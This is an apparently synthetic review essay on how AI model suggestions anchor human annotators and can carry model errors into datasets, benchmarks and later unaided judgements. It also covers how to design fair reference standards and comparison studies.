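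Raters who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the verdict was right, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, despite the warnings. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence scored 79% when the fact-checker was right, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong (64% compared with 61.5%). With no verdict to adopt, they could use the evidence to reach their own.

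That benefit disappeared in a later round, when raters from the same pool had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. On the low-confidence sentences, showing raters the evidence alone no longer helped, and showing them the full output, with verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. As Jain and colleagues' raters improved, they made fewer errors that the fact-checker's correct verdicts could fix, and its wrong verdicts could overturn more correct judgements.

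## Whether the pull outlasts the suggestions and enters new datasets

Most annotation experiments don't measure what happens after the suggestions stop. In practice, the same people may later label without the model, train new colleagues or sit on a panel that sets a reference standard, and their aided labels may train the next model. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes such a loop, in which biased outputs shape people's decisions and the results enter new training data. How much of a bias survives depends on whether people keep it after they stop using the model, and on how much of it remains in the model's labels after people correct them.

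### Errors that people keep making unaided

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from grids of dark and light cells, presented as tissue samples. Participants decided whether each sample was positive by which colour was more common, a rule they had practised beforehand. Some of them also saw the verdicts of a simulated AI, which was always wrong about samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells and right about all the others.

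In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, the aided group misclassified an average of 2.2 of ten such samples, compared with 0.7 for the unaided group. Two further experiments, with people recruited online, added a phase without the AI. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, later repeated the test with a group that never saw the AI's verdicts. For the samples the AI always got wrong, the table gives the share that people also got wrong.

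| Experiment | With the AI | After its removal | People who had not seen the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 people | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, 243 people: no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, same experiment: warned of AI errors | 32% | 15% | 6% |

Without a warning, between 45% and 87% of the extra errors remained after the AI suggestions stopped. The standard deviations are larger than the averages, so some people account for far more of these errors than others. Practising alone first did not protect participants. In the 197-person experiment, half started unaided, and their error rate on these samples rose from 7% to 37% once the AI suggestions began.

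Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the 2023 results. People may have been slow to start paying attention again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. Results from the other samples support the second explanation. Inattention should have raised errors on samples with 60% dark cells as well as on those with 40%, since the two were about equally hard. But the AI had labelled the 60% samples correctly, and people who had used it misclassified only 1% or 2% of them afterwards.

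The unaided phase also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct label. People who had used the AI put 58% of these in the class that the AI had wrongly assigned to the 40% samples, compared with 43% for people who hadn't used it. In the 197-person experiment, the figures were 74% and 53%. Some participants had apparently moved the borderline between the two classes, and many labelling conventions differ in where they draw such a borderline.

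The evidence that a warning helps is mixed. In the 2026 experiment with 243 people, the warned group made significantly more errors than the unaided group while the AI was on, but not after it was removed. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that the warning protected people, but the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly in either phase. In another of their 2026 experiments, with 198 people, those warned made fewer errors (p = 0.005), but the warning made no clear difference to how people labelled the evenly mixed samples.

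### Learning a model's bias through repeated use

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people to a model and back to other people, in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was sadder or happier on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image network trained on these answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

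Another 50 people then worked with that network. On each trial they answered, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. Before working with the network, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. While working with it, they called an average of 56.3% sad in their first answers, and the share rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer on the same faces, so they can't simply have copied it. People who saw other participants' answers instead showed no significant drift.

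The bias in the answers and the belief that they came from an AI both contributed to the effect. "More sad" answers rose to 55.3% by the last block when the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, and to 54.6% when they presented another person's answers as an AI's.

People can learn from accurate suggestions too. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Working with an algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a longer follow-up with only the biased algorithm, 50 people's estimates shifted by 5 points. That is about a fifth of the algorithm's bias, assuming the bias was again about 25 points.

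These drifts happened while people were still seeing the AI's answers, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long they last. One result suggests that better information may undo them. The 120 people used the biased algorithm and two unbiased ones in varying order, so many had already used the biased one when they reached the others. Yet the group's average bias with the unbiased algorithms was only 1.2 or 1.3 points, not significantly above where it started.

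The researchers also found an effect on social judgements, measured right after people had seen AI-generated images. People looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. When they then chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from photographs of six people, they picked the white man 38% of the time, up from 32% before seeing the images. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns showed no rise.

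*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* provides further evidence that an AI can influence people's choices while they work with it. In its first experiment, four groups started with a similar tendency toward gender stereotypes, and their choices then diverged according to the bias of the simulated AI they worked with.

### How far this resembles expert labelling

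Carry-over could be weaker or stronger in expert work than in the tissue task. Experts' habits could weaken it, since a radiologist may have read knees the same way for 20 years, while the participants had no habits because the disease was invented. But the participants also had a written rule that exposed every one of the AI's errors, and most of them noticed some. Annotators have no such rule for a doubtful knee, so they have less reason to reject where the model draws the line, which could make carry-over stronger.

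Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave the task to 86 first- and third-year medical students and again found more errors after the AI was removed. This extends the result to people in medical training, but it doesn't test medical expertise, because the task only requires comparing two colours.

A bigger gap in the evidence is how long the pull lasts. The unaided phase followed the aided one directly, and the two online experiments from 2026 took about 13 or 14 minutes in all, so they can't show whether an error would last until the next day. In the knee X-ray study, the sessions were at least 28 days apart. Adjusting for their order barely changed the estimated benefit against the panel, but this was not a sensitive test for carry-over.

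*Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, an article from SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, describes a longer case. Rickard, a clinician there, began to anticipate a model's predictions about children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. The model was in a silent trial, so its predictions weren't meant to affect care. Over three years, the share of these children whom Rickard sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%.

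The hospital's researchers call this induced belief revision and link it to collecting and labelling data. Rickard may therefore have learned from the data as well as from the model. Because there was only one clinician and no comparison group, other changes over the three years could also explain part of the fall. Fewer scans spare children an invasive test, but we can't tell from the number alone whether the right children avoided it.

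### A worked example of retraining

Suppose a model draws a tumour's border 2 mm outside where an independent expert consensus puts it. Annotators who would match the consensus if they worked unaided are given the model's outlines to correct, and they close only 40% of the gap, which leaves their labels 1.2 mm too wide. If a new model learns from these labels and the annotators correct its outlines in the same way, the next labels are 0.72 mm too wide and the ones after that 0.43 mm, so anchoring alone delays the correction but doesn't prevent it.

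The result changes if the annotators' own habits also change. Suppose that after each round, the border they would draw without suggestions shifts 20% of the way toward the labels they just produced. These figures are illustrative and were not measured in any project.

| Round | Error in labels, fixed habit | Error in labels, shifting habit | Error in annotators' unaided borders, shifting habit |
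|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 mm | 1.20 mm | 0.24 mm |
| 2 | 0.72 mm | 0.82 mm | 0.36 mm |
| 3 | 0.43 mm | 0.63 mm | 0.41 mm |
| 4 | 0.26 mm | 0.54 mm | 0.44 mm |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.46 mm | 0.46 mm |

With w as the weight on the suggestion (0.6 here) and s as the shift in habit after each round (0.2), the general result is:

final error = starting error × sw / (sw + 1 − w)

The error stops shrinking because the model and the annotators now agree, so nobody on the team would see anything to correct. The model would also score perfectly against a reference standard drawn by the same people. The remaining 0.46 mm of error would show up only in a comparison with people outside the team.

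The size of that remainder depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If annotators gave the suggestion a weight of only 0.2, the error would settle at about 0.1 mm. The 20% shift happens to match the dot experiment's follow-up, but one session of guesses about dots is weak evidence about oncologists. New annotators who arrived each round with the consensus habit would bring the error back toward zero, unless they learned the job from the team's existing labels.

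The example also assumes that each new model trains only on the latest labels, but projects often add corrections to the data they already have. If half the training set were always the original labels, with their 2 mm error, the model's error would settle at 1.43 mm even if no one's habits changed.

Another assumption is that annotators keep closing 40% of the gap however small it gets. If they didn't correct borders that were less than 1 mm off, the labels would stay 0.72 mm too wide. An error seems more likely to persist this way than through a change of habit, since annotators only have to consider an outline good enough.

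Finally, the new model has to reproduce the average border in its training labels. Glickman and Sharot's network instead amplified the bias in its labels, from 3 percentage points toward "more sad" to 15, because the labels were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, the bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, because always choosing the more common label is the best strategy when the images don't help predict the label.

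In the worked example, a model would have to multiply the error in its training labels by more than 1.67 for that error to grow despite the annotators' corrections. That seems unlikely for borders, because random slips inward and outward mostly cancel out. The risk is greater for yes-or-no labels on doubtful items, where annotators are inconsistent and a slight lean toward one answer can determine the model's output.

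Real projects do correct and retrain in this way. Sporring describes Cellpose 2.0, in which a person corrects a model's outlines and the model retrains before the next image. With this method, one annotator had to draw 167 objects by hand, compared with 663 when annotating offline. In the German tweet study, a short trial of retraining on students' own labels didn't generally make them accept more suggestions.

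### Benchmarks made from model output

Suggestions matter more when people use the resulting labels as reference answers for testing models. *Conversational Image Segmentation* (Sahoo and Gkioxari, 2026) introduces ConverSeg, which tests whether models can outline whatever a phrase describes, such as items blocking a walkway. Of its 1,687 examples, 493 use human-drawn outlines from COCO, an existing image collection, and 1,194 use outlines from SAM2, a general-purpose outlining model.

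People checked the phrase and outline in every example, then accepted or rejected the example with one click. This can remove an outline around the wrong suitcase. But an accepted outline keeps SAM2's border exactly, so a small, consistent error in the border enters the benchmark in full, which corresponds to w = 1 in the worked example.

Sahoo and Gkioxari also use the benchmark to test their own model, ConverSeg-Net, which contains SAM2's image encoder and a retrained version of the part that draws outlines. It may therefore place borders much as the SAM2 outlines that make up most of the answer key do. The human-drawn examples provide some check on this, because if ConverSeg-Net beat other models only on the SAM2 outlines, there would be reason to suspect that the similarity had raised its score.

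However, they can't settle which objects fit a phrase. The same automated system proposed the phrases and matched them to outlines for both sets, and it also produced 106,000 of ConverSeg-Net's training examples. If the system labels objects as blocking a walkway in an unusual way, the model could learn to do the same and score well for it, provided the checkers found the labels acceptable. The model's strong results on older benchmarks are reassuring about its general ability, but those benchmarks mostly test simpler descriptions.

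In *IPSM-Bench* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), experts edited a model's outlines rather than just accepting or rejecting them. The dataset contains 1,054 microscope images of zinc alloys for absorbable medical implants, with 22,179 outlined regions of a distinct material structure. SAM, the predecessor of SAM2, drew the first outlines. Two specialists with more than five years' experience then moved borders, added small regions that SAM had missed and deleted false ones.

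The quality check compared the two specialists' corrected outlines. A third expert decided cases where the Dice overlap was below 0.85, and the average overlap in the final dataset is above 0.90. Since both specialists started from SAM's outlines, some of that agreement may come from borders that neither of them moved. The paper calls the regions "manually annotated", so readers might expect outlines drawn from scratch.

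The team then uses IPSM-Bench to rank eight SAM-based methods, including its own. Plain SAM ranks close to last, with an average overlap of 29% (the shared area divided by the area that either outline covers), while the team's method scores 71.5%. The low figure suggests that the specialists changed SAM's first outlines a great deal, though SAM may have run with different settings when it drew them. The borders they left in place could still reflect a pull toward SAM, which could favour SAM-based methods over unrelated ones.

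RootPainter3D, another system in Sporring's review, allows a more direct check. One physician corrected its outlines of 933 hearts on CT scans while it continued to learn. For 20 paired outlines, the corrected versions had an average Dice overlap of 0.952 with manual ones, so the suggestions can't have moved those borders far from the manual standard. But if the same physician drew both, a change in the physician's habits would affect both and go unnoticed.

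### Relabelled training data and older tests

Researchers can also change the training labels without changing the tests. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had leading language models relabel SemCor, the standard training collection for programs that identify which dictionary sense a word has, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. They then retrained three older programs on the new labels without changing the programs' design. Scores rose by several F1 points on the unchanged test sets.

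Those test sets date from 2017 and 2022, before the relabelling models existed, so the gain can't come from test labels that the same models helped produce, as it might with ConverSeg. The new labels also can't consist mainly of one model's peculiarities, because a program that learned those would have matched the older human labels less often.

The result has other possible explanations. The test sets have been public for years, so the language models may have seen the answers during training and passed on the test sets' conventions when they relabelled SemCor. Philippov and colleagues list this kind of contamination as a general concern for public benchmarks. A rise in the total score could also hide a pull toward the models' own labelling tendencies on a minority of disputed words. And because the models relabelled SemCor without human annotators, the experiment shows that model labels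 can be good training data, but it doesn't test whether people resist a model's errors when correcting its labels.

The team also made a corrected test set, lexEN. A panel of models flagged suspicious items, and three lexicographers reviewed each one independently. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no good answer. This process can correct errors that the models flagged, but a wrong label that matched the models' answers would probably never have reached the lexicographers. The lexicographers agreed only moderately on the hard items (Fleiss' kappa = 0.54).

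Philippov and colleagues trained a new program on the relabelled SemCor, and it scored 90.5 on lexEN. They call this result only confirmatory because one of the models used in producing the training labels was also used in making lexEN. The program scored 83.6 and 87.4 on the two older test sets, which have no such link.

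## Choosing a standard and designing a fair test

A team has to decide what its labels are for before it can find out whether suggestions improved them. If the team will add them to an existing collection, they should match the labels already there. Matching isn't enough if doctors will use the labels to choose treatments, or if developers will use them to check whether a model is right.

### When the training standard is the right one

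A trial that admits patients with grade 2 knees needs every hospital to grade by the same rule, even if another rule would be equally defensible. RSNA lists uniform trial enrolment and more consistent insurance approvals among the possible benefits of AI-assisted knee grading. A database of events that many people have coded over the years also needs a consistent rule, because a new entry coded by a different one can't be compared with the old ones. In such projects, the suggestions are supposed to move annotators toward the training labels, and the gain on the training standard measures how well they do it. Calling that gain "accuracy" would still be misleading, and "agreement with the Osteoarthritis Initiative's grades" would be a clearer description for knee grading.

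This argument assumes that the training labels follow the codebook. If the original annotators drifted from it, a model can spread that drift uniformly. A team can check for drift by having someone relabel a sample of the old items using the codebook.

The original annotators may also be better experts than a panel recruited for one study. They may have had more practice with the scale, more time, or access to the patient's records. In the knee study, two of the three panel members were still in training.

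Suggestions quickly give beginners many worked examples, but beginners can follow examples without learning from them, so the argument that suggestions teach them an agreed rule is weaker. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article about diagnosing skin conditions, reports that non-experts' gains came largely from deferring to the AI. A team can test for learning by withholding the suggestions on later items and checking whether the gain remains. Learning matters if the same people are supposed to catch the model's errors, since someone who only defers can't catch them.

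### What an outside panel adds

Suppose the training labels mark ten diseased films out of 100 as healthy, and the model has learned to do the same. An annotator who finds the disease in six of those ten loses six points when scored against the training labels. If she changes those six answers because of the model's suggestions, her score goes back up. More labels from the same source would repeat the errors. A panel that has seen neither the labels nor the model's output can give her credit for the six films, provided its members don't miss the disease in them too.

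In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) object to treating any consensus as the truth. They reviewed 346 papers on annotation from seven computing conferences and argue that majority votes often record the views of the largest group of annotators and silence the rest. They cite Jury Learning, a method that lets developers choose who sits on a hypothetical jury. Changing the jury's members changed 14% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic. On a task like that, an annotator's score could differ by up to 14 percentage points between two equally careful panels.

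The panel may also have the wrong kind of expertise. Munir and colleagues cite research on simplified texts for people with intellectual disabilities, in which academic and clinical experts overestimated how much these readers would understand. Adding more experts of the same kind would probably not have corrected the mistake. The readers are the better standard, because the texts are meant for them to understand.

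These objections are strongest for judgements such as toxicity or safety, where an annotator's background affects what counts as harm. The review covers no medical journals, and it groups papers by theme without estimating how often a majority is wrong. Its views on accuracy are also hard to reconcile. Munir and colleagues criticise accuracy scores for assuming a single truth, but they also cite higher accuracy as a reason to recruit annotators with lived experience of a subject, even though measuring that accuracy also requires an answer key.

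They also overstate their criticism of agreement statistics. They write that high agreement requires eliminating dissenting annotators or labels, but clearer instructions can produce it too.

When several answers are valid, scoring against a single label can reward annotators for giving less informative labels. Suppose 60% of qualified people would call a comment insulting. Unaided annotators drawn from this population would match the majority label, "insulting", 60% of the time. If a model suggests "insulting" and 90% of annotators now choose it, their score rises by 30 percentage points, but their labels represent much less accurately how people read the comment. For such items, the reference should be the 60/40 split, and a good result leaves that split about the same.

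Munir and colleagues prefer discussion to voting. They cite work in conflict zones where disagreement over hate speech reached 71%, and argue that only local experts talking through the context can resolve such disagreement. But discussion usually ends in one label, which doesn't show whether the experts doubted it or all found it obvious.

### Making a consensus more informative

Publishing the panel's individual votes deals with much of this. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) is a good example from outside medicine. Im compared automatic methods of grading AI agents that handle airline and retail customers' requests, and needed human labels that were independent of those methods. Two people labelled 120 conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts or the benchmark's answers. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had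 followed company policy, and whether it had been right to change the customer's data or leave it alone.

The two annotators' agreement varied between these questions. Cohen's kappa was 0.69 for handling the request and 0.48 for the decision to change data. For policy, they met to clarify the criterion and judged again, but kappa was still only 0.31. They settled the remaining 80 disagreements with a written reason for each and also kept their original labels.

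The separate figures help explain why, on policy, the four automatic methods matched the final human labels an estimated 60% to 67% of the time, when answering "compliant" for every conversation would have matched 69%. The methods may be unable to detect violations, or the labels may be too inconsistent for a method that can detect them to score well. A single combined kappa would have hidden this problem. Im's panel also isn't fully independent, since one annotator was Im and the other worked at the same organisation.

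A panel's agreement can also give a rough estimate of its random errors. If two readers each err independently on a fraction e of yes-or-no items, they agree on 1 − 2e(1 − e) of them, so 68% agreement implies that each reader errs on 20% of items. The majority of three such readers is wrong about 10% of the time, so a true gain of 5 points would measure as about 4 against that majority. This calculation can't detect errors the readers share, because those count as agreement.

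Physical evidence can expose shared errors, as micro-CT did for tooth decay. Later scans or a patient's outcome can sometimes do the same, though they may take years. The evidence also has to fit the purpose of the label. Cartilage condition, for example, is a poor test of whether someone applied the Kellgren-Lawrence scale correctly.

### Building the comparison

Many projects start with only the labels annotators made with AI suggestions and the labels the model was trained on. These can't show what the suggestions changed, because nobody recorded how the annotators would have labeled the items without them.

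The simplest remedy is to have annotators record an answer before they see the suggestion. The team can then count how many answers changed toward the suggestion and how many of those changes were right by each standard. But people sometimes change an answer just because they look again. To measure this, the team can offer a second look without a suggestion on a random share of the items, then subtract the rate of change there from the rate with suggestions.

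Asking annotators to answer before they see the AI's suggestion may also change the behaviour under study. Campagner et al. (2026) measured AI's influence on decisions in four medical fields. In MRI decisions, they found substantial self-anchoring, a pull toward one's own first answer, which undermined the AI's potential benefit. Answering first may therefore protect annotators against bad suggestions but also make them resist good ones.

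A randomly assigned control group that never sees suggestions avoids this difficulty. It also captures effects that begin before annotators change any answers, such as looking less carefully because they expect help. Having the same people work with and without suggestions requires fewer participants, but habits they pick up from the model can carry over into the unaided session. A team with enough annotators could use three groups: one that works unaided, one that sees suggestions only after giving a first answer, and one that sees them immediately. Comparing the two aided groups would show how much answering first protects annotators and what drawbacks it has for them.

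Experimenters who plant wrong suggestions should also give the same items to unaided annotators, because some people would make the same mistakes without the suggestions. They could also build a consistent convention into the suggestions, for example by moving every suggested border 2 mm outward, and check whether the annotators' borders move outward too. This would measure how readily people adopt a systematic shift, without anyone having to train a model on it.

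Another option is to select items that a real model got wrong, as Baltay and colleagues did for their knee films. They took their sampling plan from Jeon, Hwang and Chen's 2025 study of DANNY, a tool meant to raise non-experts' accuracy and reduce their over-reliance on AI. Under this plan, a suggestion counts as a mistake if it differs from the repository's label. If over-reliance is measured only this way, a reduction may mean that the tool's users are reading knees better, or only that they agree more with the repository.

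When there is no trusted answer key, judges can rank the finished labels blind, as they did in Berzak and colleagues' parsing experiment. Ranking takes less work than creating a complete new reference because the judges examine only the items on which the labels differ. But it measures only which label the judges prefer, so the judges should come from outside the annotators' team. Letting them answer "equally good" or "both wrong" would help separate harmless differences of convention from real errors.

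### Scoring the difficult items separately

A study that has both standards should report results separately for agreed, disputed and indeterminate items, along with the number of items in each group. The disputed items are the most informative about conformity, but studies often have too few of them, as in the knee study, which had five.

Im's sampling method can avoid this problem. Im drew the 120 conversations from a pool of 2,160, partly according to how the automatic methods had disagreed, and then weighted each one by how common its type was in the pool. An annotation team could similarly fill half of its test set with disputed items, as long as it applies the weights afterwards.

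Weighting the results to match the mix of items in the full collection can reverse the conclusion. Suppose one item in ten is disputed in the full collection, but half of the test items are. Suggestions raise agreement with the consensus by 4 points on undisputed items and lower it by 8 on disputed ones. The simple average over the test set is a loss of 2 points, but the weighted average is a gain of 2.8. The report should include both the weighted gain and the 8-point loss, because suggestions would leave a user who cares mostly about disputed items worse off.

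If a study uses the same panel to select disputed items and to score them, some items will be in the disputed group only because a panel member made a mistake, and the study will then treat those mistakes as correct answers. It is safer to use one set of expert readings to find the disputed items and a fresh set to score them.

### A correction study that added blind outlines

A study of skull scans shows how much can depend on keeping the reference blind. Ionescu, Ráduly and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography*, trained models to outline the air spaces behind the ear (the mastoid cells) and in the middle of the skull base (the sphenoid sinus). Surgeons need to know the shape of these spaces before operating nearby.

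The team originally tested each model by having experts correct its outlines, then comparing the outlines before and after correction. While revising the paper, the researchers reclassified these comparisons as data on AI-assisted work, because seeing a model's outline can bias the expert's corrections and so carry the model's errors into the reference outline. Two experts also outlined a smaller number of the reserved cases without seeing the model's output or each other's work. The table gives the average Dice overlap, with a separate figure for each expert in the rows that involve the model.

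| Comparison | Mastoid cells | Sphenoid sinus |
|---|---|---|
| Model and experts' corrections of its outlines | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.93 |
| Model and experts' blind outlines | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.85, 0.83 |
| The two experts, both correcting | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| The two experts, both working blind | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The corrections cover 28 mastoid and 17 sphenoid cases, but the blind outlines cover only eight and ten, so Ionescu and colleagues warn against treating the figures as interchangeable. Still, for the mastoid, the mismatch between model and expert is about four to six times as large when the expert works blind.

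The sinus volumes suggest that much of this gap comes from what the experts left unchanged. The model tended to draw the sphenoid sinus too small. Its volume was typically 11% lower than in the corrected outlines. It averaged 2.0 or 2.6 ml lower than in the blind outlines, depending on the expert, which is about 21% or 28% of the 9.4 ml average in the development data. If the cases are comparable, the experts restored only about half of the missing volume that they would have included on their own. They may have considered the rest unimportant, but a reference made from their corrections would not show that it was missing.

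About 91% of the two experts' mastoid borders lay within 1 mm of each other, compared with 77% for the model and either expert. The blind Dice figures don't show this gap, and by that measure the model seems as close to each expert as the experts are to each other. Dice overlap can therefore miss differences in where people draw borders, which is often where conventions differ.

The blind outlines make the test much fairer, but they aren't an independent consensus. Both experts co-wrote the study, and they never agreed on a joint outline. The team drew only the first 15 cases for each structure by hand, so most of the training labels were corrections of earlier models' output. Blind outlines by outside specialists would show whether the model and the team share a convention about where these spaces end.

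Ionescu and colleagues found that correction took 81% to 87% less time than drawing by hand. A hospital might reasonably accept some anchoring to save that time, and it can use the blind outlines to roughly estimate how much anchoring to expect.

### Two conventions, two models and a third panel

No study described so far has randomly assigned annotators to models trained on different people's labels, which would be the cleanest way to test whether suggestions pull annotators toward the labeling convention a model learned.

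A fair test would begin with two groups of experts, A and B, who label the same images by different but consistent conventions. They might be two clinics that mark the end of an organ at different landmarks, or a strict and a lenient group of knee graders. Researchers would train several models of the same design on each group's labels, each from a different random starting point, so that they wouldn't mistake one model's quirks for the group's convention. They would then randomly assign new annotators to receive suggestions from an A model, suggestions from a B model, or no suggestions. A third panel, blind to both sets of labels and to all model output, would label the test images and could answer "can't tell".

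The main result would come from the contested images, where conventions A and B give different labels. The following figures are invented to show the calculation.

| | Share of contested images given A's label |
|---|---|
| Unaided annotators | 50% |
| A models | 80% |
| Annotators who saw A's suggestions | 62% |
| B models | 25% |
| Annotators who saw B's suggestions | 40% |

The models differ by 55 points and the annotators who used them differ by 22, so 40% of the difference between the models carried over to the annotators.

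The panel's labels then show whether the movement was an improvement. Suppose the panel agrees with A on 60% of the contested images and with B on 40%, and that the suggestions have the same effect on every image. Annotators who saw A's suggestions moved 12 points toward A, which raises their score against the panel by 12 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 2.4 points. Those who saw B's suggestions moved 10 points toward B, which lowers their score by 2 points. A study that scored these annotators only against the panel would find two small effects, although each model had moved at least a tenth of the labels on these images toward its own convention.

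On images where A and B agree, both kinds of model mostly propose the same answer, so these images would show the ordinary benefit of suggestions. A final round without suggestions would show whether the annotators had adopted a convention as their own.

The experiment would be large but feasible. Suppose each annotator labels 40 contested images, and the share given A's label varies between annotators with a standard deviation of about 13 points. With 20 people in each group, the difference between the two aided groups would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a 22-point effect would be easy to detect. Detecting a 5-point effect with 80% power would take about 100 people per group. If the conventions differ on one image in ten, the researchers would need around 400 images labelled under both conventions to find 40 contested ones, but the annotators would need to see only those 40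 and a sample of the rest. The results would apply most securely to the chosen images, and testing more contested images would be the best way to find out how far they generalise.

### Making annotators choose a label

Some projects try to reduce the pull of AI suggestions through the interface. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Singapore's government technology agency for testing chatbots and similar applications. A language model first labels each answer, for example by whether it is accurate, and highlights the relevant claims. The human reviewer sees this label but has no button to approve it and must choose a label from the full list of options.

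Making reviewers choose an answer from a list, with no approve button, probably prevents some careless approvals. It may do little against anchoring, because reviewers have already seen the model's answer and can pick the same one. Berzak and colleagues' annotators also had to take a deliberate step to approve each label, and they still approved errors. Tan and colleagues tried a tool with this rule with eight testers for three weeks, during which people reviewed about 40 outputs. The trial examined whether the tool was convenient and had no comparison group, so the rule's effect remains unknown. A simple test would be to give a randomly chosen half of the reviewers an approve button.

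The tool also uses the reviewers' labels to decide which language models may score answers automatically. A model qualifies if its average F1 across the possible labels is above 0.5. The threshold is low, since guessing at random between two equally common labels would score about 0.5. Suggestions can make it even easier for the model that made them to qualify. If that model matches the reviewers' own judgements only half the time, but they adopt one suggestion in five regardless of quality, it will match 60% of their final labels and qualify. Having reviewers label the qualifying set without suggestions would remove this advantage, and suggestions could still save time on everything else.

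### Official guidance and reporting

The FDA's 2012 guidance on image-marking software (current version September 2022) recommends a reference standard set by clinicians other than the tested readers. Its recommendations are nonbinding and meant for companies that want to market a device, so they don't cover a team that uses suggestions to build a dataset, even if the dataset later trains or tests such a device. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter for specialists in medical regulation, also stresses the need for a good reference standard in studies that compare readers with and without a device.

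The FDA published a broader draft document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025 and marked it as not for implementation. The final version is on the B-list of planned guidance in an FDA agenda.

Baltay and colleagues propose that researchers studying AI-assisted annotation report, at a minimum, how they built the reference standard, whether experts validated it, how well its readers agreed, which direction its errors run in, and how they handled ambiguous items. The minimum also includes separate over-reliance rates for missed disease and false alarms. A supplementary table from Baltay and colleagues lists the repository's label, each panel member's grade, the consensus and the model's prediction for every film, so anyone who prefers a different rule for the doubtful knees can rescore the students.

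Their list should also include the source of the suggesting model's training labels. Readers can't tell which of the two standards a study used unless they know who made those labels and whether the same people or rules produced the answer key.
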